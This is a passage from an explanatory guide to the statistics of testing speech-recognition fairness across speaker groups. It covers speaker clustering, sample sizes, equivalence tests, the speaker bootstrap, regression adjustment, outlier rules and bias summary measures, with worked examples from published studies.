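Here ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between speakers, or σb² / (σb² + σw²). With 2,000 utterances from 40 speakers, m is 50, and if ρ is 0.3 the design effect is 15.7. The 2,000 utterances then give about as much information as 127 independent ones. Recording 4,000 utterances from the same people raises this only to 130, and it cannot exceed 40/0.3, or about 133, however many recordings they make. Recording 25 utterances from each of 80 people would raise it to 244 with the original total of 2,000.

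*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, a guide to studies of whole classes of students, uses the same formula. It recommends setting m to the average group size if the sizes are similar, or to the largest size to be cautious. The same advice applies when speakers supply different numbers of utterances.

Published results give a rough estimate of ρ for speech recognition. Liu and Peng (2022), in *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation*, tested a recogniser on the harder part of LibriSpeech's test set, which has 2,939 utterances from 33 speakers. Its WER was 10.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.7% to 10.5% when they treated utterances as independent and 8.4% to 12.2% when they kept each speaker's utterances together. The second interval is 4.4 times as wide, which implies a design effect of about 19 and a ρ of about 0.2. The same calculation for the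 easier part gives a ρ of about 0.04.

Liu and Peng argue that keeping all of a speaker's utterances together can be too cautious, because utterances with very different content may be independent. Their compromise gave an interval of 8.8% to 11.7%. But a person's accent affects everything they say, so the widest interval is safer for comparing groups of people.

#### False gaps

Ignoring which utterances come from the same speaker can lead a test to show gaps that don't exist. *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (Liu, Veliche and Peng, 2021) simulated two groups with the same error rate and 5,000 utterances each, tested for a gap as if all the utterances were independent, and repeated this 1,000 times. A sound test would show a false gap about 5% of the time.

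| Speakers per group | False gaps when speakers differ a little | False gaps when speakers differ more |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.0% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 16.6% | 42.6% |

In the last column, a speaker one standard deviation above the typical one has about 1.5 times the typical error rate, which corresponds to a ρ of only about 0.09. Even a correlation this weak greatly reduces the effective sample size when each person supplies 50 utterances.

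The same researchers found what looks like a real example in LibriSpeech's test set. Men's WER was 14% lower than women's on the easier part and 34% higher on the harder part. Both differences were statistically significant when the researchers treated the utterances as independent, but neither was when they used a statistical model that allowed for differences between speakers. The two parts have only 40 and 33 speakers, so a few unusual voices could easily have produced both results.

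#### Very small groups

If a test has very few speakers, recording more speech from each one can't make up for it. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* calculates this limit for medical trials that assign whole groups of patients, such as clinics, to a treatment. With five groups on each side and a ρ above 0.079, a trial can't reliably detect a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation), even if the groups are infinitely large. The equivalent in a speech test is comparing two accents with five speakers each, however much speech each person records.

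*Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* recommends checking for this limit before starting. For a speech test, the tester multiplies the number of independent utterances the comparison would need by ρ, and each group needs more speakers than the result. In the example above, 177 × 0.2 is about 35, so each group needs more than 35 speakers.

Muller and Roberts (2026) compared ways of adapting recognisers to dysarthric speech in *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR*, using five or six test speakers. Their confidence intervals for error rates were 33 to 54 points wide, whereas retraining a model from a different random starting point usually moved its error rate by less than half a point.

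### Detecting a gap

The number of speakers needed in each group to detect a gap depends on the smallest gap worth finding (δ), the standard deviation between speakers (σ), how often the tester will accept a false alarm, and the test's power, which is how often it should find a gap of size δ if one exists.

With n speakers in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is σ × √(2/n). This is roughly how far the measured gap will typically be from the true one. A test reports a gap when the measured difference is more than zα standard errors from zero. For this to happen often enough, the true gap has to be a further zβ standard errors away, so δ = (zα + zβ) × σ × √(2/n). Solving for n gives

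n = 2 × (zα + zβ)² × σ² / δ²

For 95% confidence in a two-sided test, which looks for a gap in either direction, zα is 1.96, and for 80% power, zβ is 0.84. If σ is 15 points, detecting a 10-point gap takes 36 speakers per group (35.3, rounded up). Detecting a 3-point gap takes 393, because the number of speakers is inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

The example of a 10-point gap comes from Herron and colleagues, who label their test one-sided but give the two-sided answer of 35 speakers per group. A one-sided test looks for a gap in one direction only, such as a higher WER for Scottish callers. Its zα is 1.645, so it needs 28 speakers per group. The smaller sample is valid only if the tester chose the direction before seeing any results and would ignore a gap the other way.

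#### Estimating the standard deviation

The 15-point figure is only an example. If both groups varied as much as the speakers with Parkinson's disease did on the Speech Accessibility Project Challenge's baseline system (19.3 points), detecting a 10-point gap would take 59 speakers per group instead of 36. The tester therefore needs to estimate the variation for the kind of speaker and system in the test, from earlier results or a pilot. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which adapts sample-size formulas to language-model tests with related questions, also takes its variances from earlier data.

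A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of how much error rates vary between speakers. If ten pilot speakers have a standard deviation of 15 points, the true value could plausibly be from about 10 to 27 points, so the main test might need as few as 17 speakers per group or as many as 118. These ranges are too narrow when a few speakers have very high error rates. Planning for a standard deviation above the pilot's estimate is safer.

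Herron and colleagues drop speakers whose WER is more than three standard deviations from the mean, because they may not reflect the group. This lowers the standard deviation and the number of speakers needed. But speakers with a very high WER often matter most to a claim that a system works for everyone, so a tester should keep them unless the recording was faulty.

### Showing that there is no meaningful gap

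If a company tests 35 speakers per group and finds no statistically significant gap, it has almost no evidence that its system treats both groups equally, because the test would miss a true gap of 3 points about 87% of the time. Mistaking a non-significant result for evidence of no difference is common. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of these conclusions rested on a non-significant result.

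An equivalence test starts from the assumption that there is a meaningful gap between groups, and the data must rule it out. The tester first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest gap that will still count as no meaningful difference. Lakens describes a method that uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction. The tester calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap and checks whether all of it lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each of the two tests has a 5% chance of error.

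With a margin of 3 points, a standard deviation of 15 points and 429 speakers per group, a measured gap of 0.8 points gives an interval from −0.9 to 2.5 points, and the system passes. A measured gap of 1.5 points gives an interval from −0.2 to 3.2 points, and the system fails, although this gap isn't statistically significant either.

When the true gap is zero, the number of speakers needed is

n = 2 × (zα + zβ/2)² × σ² / margin²

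where zα is 1.645 and zβ/2 is 1.28 for 80% power. The table compares the two kinds of test for a standard deviation of 15 points:

| Size of gap or margin | Speakers per group to detect a gap of this size | Speakers per group to show that the gap is smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 36 | 39 |
| 5 points | 142 | 155 |
| 3 points | 393 | 429 |
| 2 points | 883 | 964 |

Showing parity within a given margin takes only slightly more speakers than detecting a gap of that size. Parity tests need many speakers because their margins are usually much smaller than the gaps researchers look for. The last column is a best case, since it assumes no true gap. With a 3-point margin, a test needs about 700 speakers per group if the true gap is 1 point and about 2,800 if it is 2 points.

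With fewer than 136 speakers per group, a test cannot show that two groups are within 3 points of each other, because the confidence interval would be too wide even if the measured gap were exactly zero. Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in medical AI in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*. They examined a model that predicts whether colorectal cancer will return. Data on 4,230 patients were enough to test whether some measures of its accuracy were equal between groups, but there was essentially no chance of showing equality on others, such as the share of recurrences the model missed.

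A claim of parity across four accents requires all six pairs of accents to pass. To have at least an 80% chance of this when all the true gaps are zero, a cautious plan needs about 712 speakers per accent, compared with 429 for a single pair.

#### Choosing the margin

Watson and colleagues say the margin should be chosen for each use on ethical and clinical grounds, not taken from a rule of thumb in another field. For a speech product, it helps to express the margin as work for the user. For example, a 3-point gap means three more errors per hundred words.

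Watson and colleagues use a ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 as an example margin, and they show that the result can also depend on whether the margin applies to successes or failures. If a model catches 90% of cases in one group and 75% in another, the ratio of successes is 0.83, which is inside the margin, but the ratio of failures is 2.5 (25% to 10%), which is far outside it. Similarly, a company could report WERs of 10% and 25% as accuracies of 90% and 75% and present them as nearly equal.

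#### A claim of equality at 2 points

In *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026) ran an equivalence test on software that detects AI-generated voices, using 10,240 real and cloned recordings. With a strict 99% confidence interval, they concluded that the software's accuracy differed by no more than their chosen margin of 2 points between men and women, younger and older speakers, and speakers from the eastern and western US.

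However, their formula treats every recording as independent, although the same voices recur in the data. The detector was 98.7% accurate for eastern speakers and 97.7% for western ones, and the interval for the gap was 0.3 to 1.7 points. A design effect of about 2 would raise the upper end to 2 points, and the system would no longer pass. If 100 people had supplied the recordings, a ρ of 0.01 would be enough to produce that design effect. The researchers also split the recordings at random to estimate chance variation, but a random split puts the same people in both halves, so it can't show the effect of having few speakers.

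#### Floor claims need fewer speakers

A floor claim compares one group with a fixed limit, so only that group's average is uncertain, and the test only has to show that its WER is below the limit. The formula becomes n = (zα + zβ)² × σ² / δ², where δ is the distance between the group's true WER and the limit, and zα is 1.645. With a limit of 15% and a standard deviation of 15 points, the test needs 56 speakers if the true WER is 10% and 348 if it is 13%. A company therefore needs far fewer speakers to support its claim when its system's WER is well below the limit.

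### Rare failures

Some failures are too rare for an average to be useful. If a tester checks 100 recordings from a group and finds no hallucinations, the true rate could still be about 3%. In general, if n independent recordings contain no failures, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean recordings is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

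Drug-safety researchers use this rule for side effects that didn't appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* adds that it works for subgroups, such as age groups. A tester should therefore apply it to each stratum separately. If a test has 100 clean recordings from each of six accents, the limit is 0.5% for the whole test but 3% for each accent. In the aphasia audit, Whisper hallucinated in about 1.2% of recordings of people with aphasia. At that rate, a test with 100 recordings would find no hallucinations about 30% of the time.

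The rule assumes that recordings are independent, but recordings from the same person are not, because some people's speech triggers hallucinations more often than others'. A cautious tester can count speakers instead of recordings. If 60 people each make 20 recordings and none contains a hallucination, up to about 5% of people like them might still get at least one hallucination in 20 recordings.

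Estimating a rate takes more data than setting an upper limit on it. Brümmer and de Villiers (2011), in *The BOSARIS Toolkit*, a guide to evaluating software that recognises speakers by voice, recommend at least 30 errors. With 30 independent errors, the true rate will usually be within about 30% of the estimate. If a failure happens in 1.2% of recordings, getting 30 errors takes about 2,500 recordings per group. Brümmer and de Villiers found that the rule works well in practice, but note that it also assumes trials are independent.

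The same reasoning applies to claims about individual speakers. To show that at least nine in ten speakers in a group have a WER below 15%, a tester needs 29 speakers who all meet the limit. If one of them misses it, the tester needs 46 speakers in total.

### Crossing accents, ages and noise levels

Dividing speakers in several ways at once multiplies the number needed. Testing four accents with 36 speakers each takes 144 people. Splitting each accent by two genders and three age bands makes 24 groups, which takes 864 people at 36 per group.

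Testing whether one gap is larger than another takes even more speakers, because four averages contribute uncertainty instead of two. To find out whether the gap between two accents is 10 points wider for women than for men, a tester needs 71 speakers in each of the four groups, or 284 in total. Detecting a 5-point difference would take 283 per group.

Existing collections quickly run short of speakers when divided into narrow groups. Meta labelled the 593 speakers in Fair-Speech by gender, age, ethnicity, first language and socioeconomic background. When Herron and colleagues combined all five traits, they had too few speakers to reach conclusions about many first languages, even after merging the uncommon ones. They then compared only first language and ethnicity, dropping the other three traits, which had shown no broad effect on WER. Whisper's highest WER was for a small subgroup of Native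 Hawaiian speakers, although its WER for Native Hawaiians overall was much lower than for Black speakers. Herron and colleagues warn that picking out the extremes among many tiny groups is likely to mislead.

Testing every speaker at every noise level saves people in two ways. Five noise levels and four accents would take 720 speakers if each person took part at only one level, and 144 if everyone takes part at all five. Comparing people with themselves also removes much of the variation between speakers. If each speaker's WERs in quiet and in noise have a correlation r, and both have a standard deviation σ, then

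standard deviation of the change = σ × √(2 × (1 − r))

If WER has a standard deviation of 15 points across speakers, and the correlation between the same speakers' WERs in the two conditions is 0.8, the change in WER has a standard deviation of 9.5 points. Detecting a 5-point rise then takes 29 speakers if the same people are tested in both conditions, or 142 per condition if different people are tested in each.

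Comparing two systems on the same speakers has the same advantage. Muller and Roberts could detect a 1.3-point difference between two ways of adapting a recogniser, despite having so few test speakers. Their interval for the difference was only about 2 points wide.

Measuring a 10-point gap between accents at a given noise level still takes 36 speakers per accent, even if everyone is tested in every condition. It probably takes more in heavy noise, because WER tends to vary more between people when the task is hard.

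### When a group is too small

Some groups are too rare for a tester to find enough speakers. Recruiting more people for the comparison group helps a little. With only 20 speakers from the rare group, the tester can still detect a 10-point gap by recording 151 people in the other group. With 17 or fewer, no number of comparison speakers is enough. Watson and colleagues also found, in medical data, that unequal groups require more people in total. One of their tests needed about 900 patients with equal groups and 2,600 when one group made up a tenth of the total.

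Recording each person more often makes that person's result more reliable, but it doesn't make up for having too few speakers. In *Design Guidelines for Inclusive Speaker Verification Evaluation Datasets*, Hutiri, Gorce and Ding (2022) repeatedly made new test sets from recordings of the same 215 British, 54 Canadian and 26 Indian speakers. The results varied most for the Indian speakers. The speakers were the same each time, so this variation doesn't include the effect of choosing different people. The researchers recommend at least 500 pairs of recordings per speaker, but leave open how many speakers a test needs.

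A tester who can't find enough speakers has three honest options.

**Merging the group with others** hides the people in it. The merged group can also need more speakers than expected, because the differences between the original groups add to the spread. If two equally large groups have average WERs of 10% and 30% and a standard deviation of 15 points each, the merged group has a standard deviation of 18 points and needs 52 speakers instead of 36 to detect a 10-point gap.

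**Reporting results speaker by speaker** suits severe speech impairment. Alsayegh and Masood reported results this way for their eight speakers with dysarthria, and treated the figures as describing only those people. Readers can't generalise from such results, because even if a system works well for all five speakers in a group, it could fail up to 45% of similar people. The tester can make the limits clear by stating the smallest gap the test could have detected reliably, which is about 13 points for 20 speakers per group.

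A company that tested too few speakers with Down syndrome, for example, can say so and make no claim about them. This avoids a false promise, but it leaves those customers with no information, and it may suit a company that would rather not know how well its system works for them. If the company also states how many speakers the claim would need, readers can see how far short the test fell.

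## Comparing groups without being misled

A test with enough speakers and carefully scored transcripts can still show a misleading gap between groups. One unusual speaker can pull up a small group's average, and two groups with different accents may also differ in age or in how noisy their homes are. In a sound analysis, the tester calculates each speaker's WER, averages these within each stratum, resamples whole speakers to see how uncertain the averages are, and fits a statistical model to account for other differences between the groups.

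### The speaker bootstrap

Suppose a test has five speakers in each of two groups:

| | Speakers' WERs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4%, 6%, 8%, 10%, 12% | 8% |
| Group B | 5%, 9%, 12%, 14%, 40% | 16% |

The gap is 8 points, but most of it comes from one person. Without the speaker at 40%, group B's average would be 10%. The speaker bootstrap measures how much a gap depends on who happened to take part, by imitating many repeats of the test with slightly different people:

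1. Draw five speakers at random from group A, returning each one to the pool before the next draw, so that some people may come up twice and others not at all.
2. Draw five speakers from group B in the same way.
3. Average each set of five and subtract to get a gap.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, sort the gaps, and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is a 95% confidence interval.

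One round might draw speakers with error rates of 6%, 12%, 6%, 4% and 10% from group A (average 7.6%) and 40%, 5%, 12%, 40% and 9% from group B (average 21.2%), a gap of 13.6 points. Another might draw 8%, 8%, 10%, 4% and 12% (8.4%) and 5%, 14%, 9%, 14% and 12% (10.8%), a gap of 2.4 points. About a third of the rounds miss the 40% speaker. Over many rounds, the interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 21 points, so results from these ten people aren't enough to show whether the system is worse for group B.

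With so few speakers, even this interval is too narrow. Welch's t-interval, a textbook formula that accounts for small samples, runs from about −9 to 25 points. The two methods give more similar intervals as the number of speakers grows.

Each time the bootstrap draws a speaker, it includes all of that speaker's utterances. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, simulated two recognisers with true WERs of 10.0% and 9.5% on 3,000 utterances in blocks of 30, as if 100 people had each recorded 30. When errors within a block had a correlation of 0.4, drawing single utterances produced 95% intervals that contained the true difference only 41% of the time. Even with a correlation of 0.05, the figure was 78%. With whole blocks, it stayed at about 95%.

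To compare two systems on the same speakers, the tester should use the same draw for both, so that differences between speakers largely cancel out. Liu and Peng did this with recordings of meetings, where one system's WER was 1.8 points lower. The interval for that difference was 1.67 to 1.94 points when they drew utterances and 1.51 to 2.09 when they drew blocks. Both intervals exclude zero, but with intervals this wide, a lead of 0.2 points would have been distinguishable from zero only when drawing utterances.

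### Mixed-effects Poisson regression

The bootstrap shows how uncertain a gap is, but not whether accent or some other difference produced it. For that, Liu and colleagues proposed mixed-effects Poisson regression, a model that predicts the number of errors in each utterance:

expected errors = words × exp(group effect + speaker effect + effects of other factors)

"Words" is the length of the reference, so the expected number of errors doubles when the length doubles. The exp function turns the sum of the effects into a multiplier. The Poisson distribution suits ASR because it describes counts with no upper limit, and an utterance can have more errors than words.

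A mixed-effects model combines fixed and random effects. Group, age and noise are fixed effects, and the model estimates each one directly because the tester wants to know its size. Individual speakers matter only as examples of a larger population, so the model treats their effects as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. The more speakers differ, the more uncertain the estimates of the group effects become.

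The result is a WER ratio. If group B's effect is 0.4 higher than group A's, the ratio is exp(0.4), or about 1.5, so a speaker from group B would have about 1.5 times the WER of an otherwise similar speaker from group A, such as 12% instead of 8%. If the interval for the ratio includes 1, the test hasn't established a gap.

To check the method, Liu and colleagues simulated two groups with the same underlying word error rate (WER). They added a nuisance factor that raised errors by about 11% to 90% of one group's utterances and 10% of the other's. A plain comparison of the groups produced a false gap in 83% of 1,000 simulated tests, while a regression that included the nuisance factor produced one in 5%.

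The model can also include a random effect for each word and each utterance, as some of Mojarad and Tang's models of African American English do. This keeps a hard word that many people say from counting as many independent pieces of evidence.

The Poisson model can't use an utterance with an empty reference, because the expected number of errors would always be zero, so testers have to count hallucinations during silence separately. Runaway transcripts also break the Poisson assumption that the variance of a count equals its average. *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation* (Liu, 2026) models insertions separately from deletions and substitutions, because only insertions can exceed the number of words in the reference.

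### Fair-Speech, one trait at a time

Fair-Speech, Meta's set of about 26,500 voice commands from 593 US speakers, shows how much the choice of analysis can matter. Veliche and colleagues published these WERs for Whisper large-v2:

| Trait | WER |
|---|---|
| Gender | Women 3.9%, men 7.9% |
| Age | 18–22: 4.5%, 23–30: 4.6%, 31–45: 7.5%, 46–65: 3.7% |
| Ethnicity | White 4.0%, Black 9.5%, five other groups 3.7–5.1% |
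| Income | Up to $50,000: 5.4%, $50,000–100,000: 6.4%, above: 3.6% |
| First language | English 6.1%, other 3.8% |

Some of these gaps are strange. Men have twice the WER of women, and people aged 31 to 45 have twice the WER of slightly older people. The groups also differ in more than one trait. For example, the 180 Black speakers include many more men than women.

In May 2026, Herron and colleagues reanalysed the dataset with three open recognisers: Whisper medium, Wav2Vec2 and XLS-R, a related model initially trained on 53 languages. When they compared speakers by one trait at a time, they found the same pattern. Men's WER was about double women's, the 31–45 group did worse than every other age group, and speakers of several other first languages did better than average. They treated the age gap as a warning sign because voices change little in middle age, so a gap between neighbouring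 age groups probably means that the groups differ in something else.

They then compared only subgroups that matched on every other recorded trait, such as men and women with the same age band, ethnicity, income band and first language. The average gaps for age and gender disappeared. In some combinations women had a much higher WER than men, and in others the reverse was true. Ethnicity was the only trait that still mattered, with a higher WER for Black speakers and a lower one for White speakers.

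When Herron and colleagues did a follow-up comparison by first language and ethnicity, they split only the native English speakers by ethnicity, because almost everyone with another first language belonged to a single ethnic group. Black native English speakers had the highest WER in all three systems. Otherwise, they found no consistent link between WER and being a native speaker.

The result for Black speakers is strong because it held after matching and in all three systems, and it agrees with earlier studies. The evidence that gender doesn't matter is much weaker. With first language reduced to English or other, the five traits make 336 combinations, so there are fewer than two speakers per combination on average. Averaging across combinations also gives each one equal weight, so a gender gap that existed mainly among Black speakers would almost vanish from the average.

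The published figures suggest this may have happened. Speakers who aren't Black have an average WER of about 4.0% with Whisper large-v2. Even if all 180 Black speakers were men, the ethnic mix alone would give men a WER of about 7.6% and women about 4.0%. The actual gap is slightly larger, and the dataset includes some Black women, so something else must contribute. The systems may do especially badly with Black men, who also had a higher WER than Black women in the 2020 study of five commercial recognisers.

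Regression can also change how groups compare. Veliche and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects Poisson model to the results of one of their own recognisers. In the plain averages, Hispanic speakers had a slightly higher WER than Black speakers (5.1% against 4.9%), but in the regression their WER was 0.54 times that of Black speakers. This is probably because the model describes a typical speaker, while the plain averages include every error, including those of a few people with very high WERs. Testers should therefore publish the plain averages next to the WER ratios. Veliche and colleagues also fitted the model to one trait at a time, so their ratio of 1.39 for men against women isn't adjusted for ethnicity.

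### Dropping outliers and noisy recordings

Herron and colleagues dropped speakers and utterances more than three standard deviations from the mean and removed recordings with an SNR below 10 dB. Some speakers had an average WER above 100%, which the researchers attributed to anomalies of the individual rather than the system.

In a test of inclusivity, a rule that removes outliers can remove the very speakers the system fails. Suppose the system has a word error rate (WER) of 5% for 95 speakers in a group and 80% for the other five. The mean is 8.75% and the standard deviation is about 16 points, so the five speakers are more than four standard deviations above the mean. After the rule removes them, the group's WER is 5%, and the system looks excellent even though it fails one speaker in 20.

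If 15 of the 100 speakers had a WER of 80%, the rule would keep them all. When a share p of speakers has one WER and the rest have another, the minority's distance from the mean is √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations, which is more than 3 only when p is below 10%. The rule therefore removes the speakers the system fails only if they are rare.

Removing noisy recordings can also exclude some groups more than others. Herron and colleagues point out that low-income speakers in Fair-Speech, for example, are more likely to record in noise or on old equipment. The rule also removes more recordings from soft-spoken people, including many with Parkinson's disease. If the claim covers everyday use, these recordings belong in the test.

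Testers should remove a recording only for a fault unrelated to the system's performance, such as an empty file, the wrong person speaking or a transcript that belongs to another recording. They should list these faults before seeing any scores. Someone should listen to the recordings of every speaker with an extreme WER, because a mismatched transcript can produce one. The report should give the number of exclusions in each stratum and the results with and without the excluded recordings.

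### Which differences to adjust for

Researchers disagree about how much to adjust a gap for other differences between the groups. Herron and colleagues recommend adjusting for as many recorded traits as possible. In their example, 1 in 20 men in a test have Parkinson's disease, but 1 in 100 women do. Men would have a higher WER partly because of the disease, so a developer who tried to fix a gender gap would be working on the wrong problem.

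Liu also shows, using synthetic speech, that a gap between groups can come from the questions they ask. Female voices read 800 of 1,000 hard questions and only 200 of 1,000 easy ones, and male voices read the rest. Liu generated scores for the answers that depended on question difficulty, not on the voice. In a plain comparison, answers to male voices scored 12% higher. Adjusting for the meaning of the questions removed the gap.

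Adjusting for a factor such as audio quality can also hide a real problem, because a caller with a bad phone line still gets a bad transcript. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) call such factors "benign" explanations for differences between groups, but add that they don't lessen the harm.

Matched and unmatched comparisons serve different purposes. Suppose a bank finds a gap of 8 points between Scottish and southern English callers, which falls to 3 points when it compares callers of the same age with the same background noise. Customers experience the 8-point gap, so that is the figure for judging a claim of equal service. The 3-point gap is closer to the effect of speech itself. The other 5 points are linked to differences in age and noise, so better handling of noise might help Scottish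 callers more than new accent data would.

An unmatched comparison shows the gap users experience only if the speakers in each group resemble that group's real users. The raw gender gap in Fair-Speech isn't a reliable measure of that gap, because it partly reflects which men and women Meta recruited. A useful rule is to adjust for differences that arise by chance in the test and keep those that would also appear when people use the product. In a test with audiobooks, some readers happen to get harder books, so adjusting for the text is reasonable. In free speech, word choice is part of how people talk, so adjusting for it would hide errors they would experience.

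Liu tested Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts speech, on LibriSpeech. In the easier half, men's word error rate was 0.72 times women's. Adjusting for differences between speakers and sentences raised the ratio to about 0.80, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.04. Liu concludes that speakers and sentences, rather than gender, largely explain the gaps. But the interval is also consistent with men having an error rate 38% lower than women's, so this half of the test doesn't settle the question.

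Liu and colleagues object to matching because it discards informative recordings that have no counterpart, and because a good match may not exist. Regression keeps all the recordings, but the tester has to assume how each factor affects errors. The simplest model assumes that noise multiplies everyone's errors by the same amount. Tests that combined noise and accent have contradicted this assumption. If the matched comparison and the regression disagree, the tester should report both.

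### Many comparisons and the worst of many groups

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will find a false gap in an average of one out of 20 comparisons between groups that don't differ. Veliche and colleagues compared every pair of groups within each trait, and 16 of the 32 comparisons were statistically significant. If no real differences existed, they would have expected about 1.6. Most of the 16 gaps are probably real, but the weakest may not be.

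Holm's method deals with this problem. The tester sorts the p-values (the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups were equal) from smallest to largest. With 32 comparisons, the smallest has to be below 5%/32, the next below 5%/31 and so on, and the tester stops at the first one that fails. Two of the age gaps in Fair-Speech, with intervals that begin at 1.05 and 1.06, would not pass.

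A parity claim needs no such correction, because extra comparisons only make it harder to pass.

Picking out the worst group creates a different problem. Suppose the true WER is 10% for every group, the standard deviation between speakers is 15 points and each group has 20 speakers. Chance alone then produces roughly these results on average:

| Number of groups | WER of the worst-looking group | Gap between best and worst |
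|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.9% | 3.8 points |
| 5 | 13.9% | 7.8 points |
| 10 | 15.2% | 10.3 points |
| 20 | 16.3% | 12.5 points |

With 100 speakers per group, the expected gap among ten groups would still be 4.6 points. The gaps that Metzger and colleagues measured for the worst accent in each dataset include some of this inflation.

A simulated drug trial in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) shows the same effect. The drug didn't work in one subgroup. For that subgroup, the ordinary estimate was correct on average, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 95% of the time. For whichever subgroup seemed worst in each simulation, the estimate was biased and the intervals contained the true value only 81% of the time. In about half the simulations, the subgroup that seemed worst was not the one in which the drug failed.

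Naming the important groups in advance avoids the problem. If an unexpected group turns out worst, the tester can record new speakers from it. A cheaper option is to split the existing speakers into two halves, find the worst group in one and measure its WER in the other.

#### Correcting the spread between groups

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that chance inflates every common summary of differences between groups, including the largest gap, the ratio and the variance. For the variance there is a simple correction:

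corrected variance = variance of the groups' WERs − average squared standard error

In the example with 20 speakers per group, each group's standard error is 3.35 points, or 11.25 when squared. If ten groups have WERs with a standard deviation of 4 points, the variance is 16. Subtracting 11.25 leaves 4.75, so the true standard deviation between groups is probably closer to 2.2 points. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the estimate is zero.

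A bootstrap tends to overestimate this variance unless corrected, because resampling adds noise to what is already in the data. Lum and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 100 groups with identical accuracy, and none of the usual 95% intervals contained the true variance of zero. When they subtracted both sources of noise, more than 99% of the intervals did. The speaker bootstrap for the gap between two groups chosen in advance doesn't have this bias.

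Dropping small groups would also reduce the noise, but Lum and colleagues warn that this further marginalises people who are already marginalised.

### Crossed groups

Intersectional groups, such as Black men, are defined by several traits at once. A system may do worse for such a group than its separate results by race and gender would suggest. Suppose WER is 10% for white women, 14% for white men and 20% for Black women. If the effects of race and gender simply add up, Black men would have a WER of 24%. If their WER were 32%, the extra 8 points would be an interaction between race and gender.

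Herlihy and colleagues looked for an interaction between race and gender in the 2020 data on five commercial recognisers, using 4,282 clips from 105 speakers. They found strong evidence of one when they treated every clip as independent, but the evidence disappeared when they first averaged each speaker's clips. A model that added the effects of race and gender then fitted well. They interpret this as evidence for additive effects, not as proof that there is no interaction. With fewer than 30 speakers per group on average, the analysis could easily miss one.

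The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) reports that average word error rate (WER) can improve while gaps persist or widen for the worst-served groups when speakers are grouped by more than one trait. Even when a system performs equally well across groups, its performance can vary widely between individual speakers.

Shrinkage gives steadier estimates for tiny groups by pulling each group's WER towards the overall average:

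estimate = overall WER + w × (group's WER − overall WER)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ is how much groups truly differ, σ is the standard deviation between speakers and n is the number of speakers in the group. Suppose the overall WER is 10%, τ is 5 points and σ is 15 points. A group with 4 speakers and a measured WER of 25% gets an estimate of 14.6%. With 36 speakers, the estimate would be 22%.

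In *SureMap*, Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) tested a more elaborate version on Common Voice, using Whisper's smallest model and groups defined by age and sex. The method's estimates were more accurate than plain averages, mainly for small groups. When 20 simulated customers of the same recogniser shared their group averages, the estimates were 2 to 3.5 times as accurate as plain averages.

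Khodak and colleagues warn that shrinkage makes gaps look smaller, which could lead to overly optimistic conclusions. A company that recruited few speakers would also get a better result for its worst group, because shrinkage would move that group's estimate closer to the average. Shrunken figures are useful for deciding which groups to test next. A floor or parity claim should use the unshrunken figures with their intervals.

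### Single-number summaries of bias

Developers often want one number for how unequal a system is. Patel and colleagues compared several such measures on Dutch recognisers. The table compares their own recogniser, before and after extra training on altered recordings, with Whisper Small. All were tested on the same five groups of younger, older and non-native speakers reading aloud. The "norm" group is adult native speakers. Whisper's average WER is recalculated from its five group results.

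| Measure | Dutch recogniser | Same, trained on altered copies too | Whisper Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average WER | 40.0% | 37.2% | 42.4% |
| Standard deviation between groups | 15.3 points | 16.3 points | 15.6 points |
| Average gap to the best group | 23.2 points | 23.6 points | 21.1 points |
| The same, relative to the best group's WER | 108% | 128% | 83% |
| Average gap to the norm group | 30.5 points | 30.3 points | 25.3 points |
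| The same, relative to the norm group's WER | 321% | 440% | 148% |

The extra training made the Dutch recogniser less fair on four of the five bias measures, but slightly narrowed the gap to the norm group, which is the fifth. Whisper had less bias than the retrained recogniser on all five measures, yet its word error rate was higher for all five groups and for the norm group, where it was 17.1% against 6.9%. A buyer who chose between the two by any of these bias measures would therefore get the system that makes more errors for every group.

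Each summary leaves something out:

| Summary | What it hides |
|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst group | All the groups in between, and how high the error rates are |
| Ratio of worst to best | The number of extra errors, especially when the best group's WER is near zero |
| Average gap to the best group | Whether one group is far behind or several are slightly behind. The best group can also differ between systems |
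| Average gap to a norm group | The tester's choice of norm. Groups that do better than the norm can cancel out groups that do worse |
| Standard deviation between groups | Which groups do badly |
| Median WER of a group's speakers | Up to half of the speakers, however badly the system serves them |

A system with better overall accuracy can also have a larger relative gap between accents. On the call-centre recordings of Beck and colleagues, NVIDIA's Parakeet V3 had a lower average WER than its Canary-1B (9.2% versus 11.2%) but a larger relative gap between the best and worst accents (48% versus 26%).

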